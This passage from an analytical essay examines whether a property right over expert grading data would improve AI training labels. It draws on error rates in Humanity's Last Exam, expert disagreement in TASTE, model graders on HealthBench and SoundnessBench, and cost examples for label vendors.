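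In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues estimated the rate of expert disagreement at about 18 percent, or 25 percent if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argue that one reviewer often misses something another knows, such as a decades-old paper. Their estimate for the whole public test was 15.4 percent, which is still high for a test that was meant to have unambiguous answers.

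In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions about a year after the release. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They accepted a question only if they found no serious ambiguity, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters were wrong. But the original test had been marking many correct answers as mistakes, and models' scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the items where they corrected a faulty question or answer.

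Each repair took two independent teams of experts and a final decision by a third group. The prizes averaged $200 per published question, and careful repair could easily cost more. A vendor with a property right could have charged for the original test throughout the year before these corrections.

The organizers maintained their test, which supports the argument about reputation. They paid people to report errors, hired students to solve a sample, and planned an updated version. But they did this for a test they were giving away. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba corrected the test, and they would have had to negotiate with Scale AI to do so if it had not been public.

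### How far researchers agree about research

Some judgments have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals written by a language model. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After they had talked in pairs, and counting only strong preferences, agreement rose to 68 percent. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

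The final test has 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement is 77 percent, or 83 percent by a more conventional measure that covers only 50 of the pairs. Discussion improved the labels, and a vendor could pay for it. But part of the improvement came from leaving out pairs with close scores. A vendor could also advertise more consistent data by deleting such cases, even though they are the ones on which buyers most need an expert's help.

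The 77 percent figure is also a practical limit on consistency. No fee or property right would probably get researchers to agree on 95 percent of pairs like these, even if a developer demanded it, because the researchers who still disagree have already read carefully, talked, and reported strong confidence.

### When models do the grading

Developers increasingly get training signals without asking an expert about each answer. They may use AI feedback, where a model grades or compares answers, often using written instructions, or automatic checking, where a program tests the answer, for example by running code or verifying a proof. If these methods replace most expert labels, a right that increased the supply of labels would be worth less.

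Models are already good substitutes for physicians in routine medical grading. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1, now an old model, agreed with HealthBench's physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Both rates ranged from 55 to 75 percent by HealthBench's measure. In the rubric experiment described at the start, a model trained on AI-written rubrics did about as well as one trained on physicians' rubrics, as long as the AI writing the rubrics had a reference answer. Someone still has to supply reliable reference answers, but one answer can support thousands of automatic grades.

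Models have done worse at judging research. In August 2026 the best model on *TASTE* matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and most models were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The gap may close soon, since the same model reached 69 percent on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.3, an older open model, recognized all the research proposals that experts considered sound but identified only 5.4 percent of the weak ones as weak. A stricter prompt raised the share of weak proposals it identified to 55.6 percent but lowered the share of sound proposals it recognized to 74.4 percent. A developer that used the original prompt to grade research ideas would have approved nearly all of them, and would have needed expert labels to discover the problem.

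Experts and models can also work together. To check Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for conflicts between the models' answers and the official one. Experts then decided which answer was right. An article from Rutgers University reports that leading AI labs have largely moved from buying simple labels to buying complex demonstrations of professional work. So expert judgment is still scarce for difficult professional tasks, checking AI graders and settling disputes, but much less scarce for ordinary preference labels.

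A property right may not increase supply if developers can use AI grades instead. Each of the five developers in the cardiology example gains $300,000 from expert grades. Suppose AI grades would give each of them $180,000 of benefit after costs. Each would then pay at most $120,000 for the expert grades, or $600,000 in total. The vendor couldn't cover its $1 million cost even if nobody copied the data, because a right over physicians' grades doesn't stop developers from generating grades with a model.

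The vendor might do better by selling only the grades that models can't supply. It could let the models grade the 9,000 easier answers and pay three cardiologists $100 each to grade each of the 1,000 hardest. That would cost $300,000. If the expert grades were worth an extra $100,000 to each developer, none would order them alone, but three licences would cover the cost. A property right could therefore make the expert grading viable, but the vendor would have to sell those licences before a better model learned to grade the hardest answers too.

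### When premise 5 holds

Premise 5 is most plausible for a small dataset of hard cases when buyers can measure whether it improves on AI grades. Those buyers would pay for accuracy, and a vendor that expected repeat sales would have a reason to provide it. Copyright already covers much of this material if the experts write critiques and rubrics, so the property right would mainly help with plain grades.

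There is little evidence that stronger rights would produce better judgments for ordinary labels. A property right would bring vendors more money but wouldn't help buyers identify wrong labels, and the experiments suggest that extra money improves work only when people can do better by trying harder. The methods with the best evidence include clear instructions, repeated grading, discussion and later correction. Buyers can require all of these in a contract, and could start by paying a second expert to grade the same cases.
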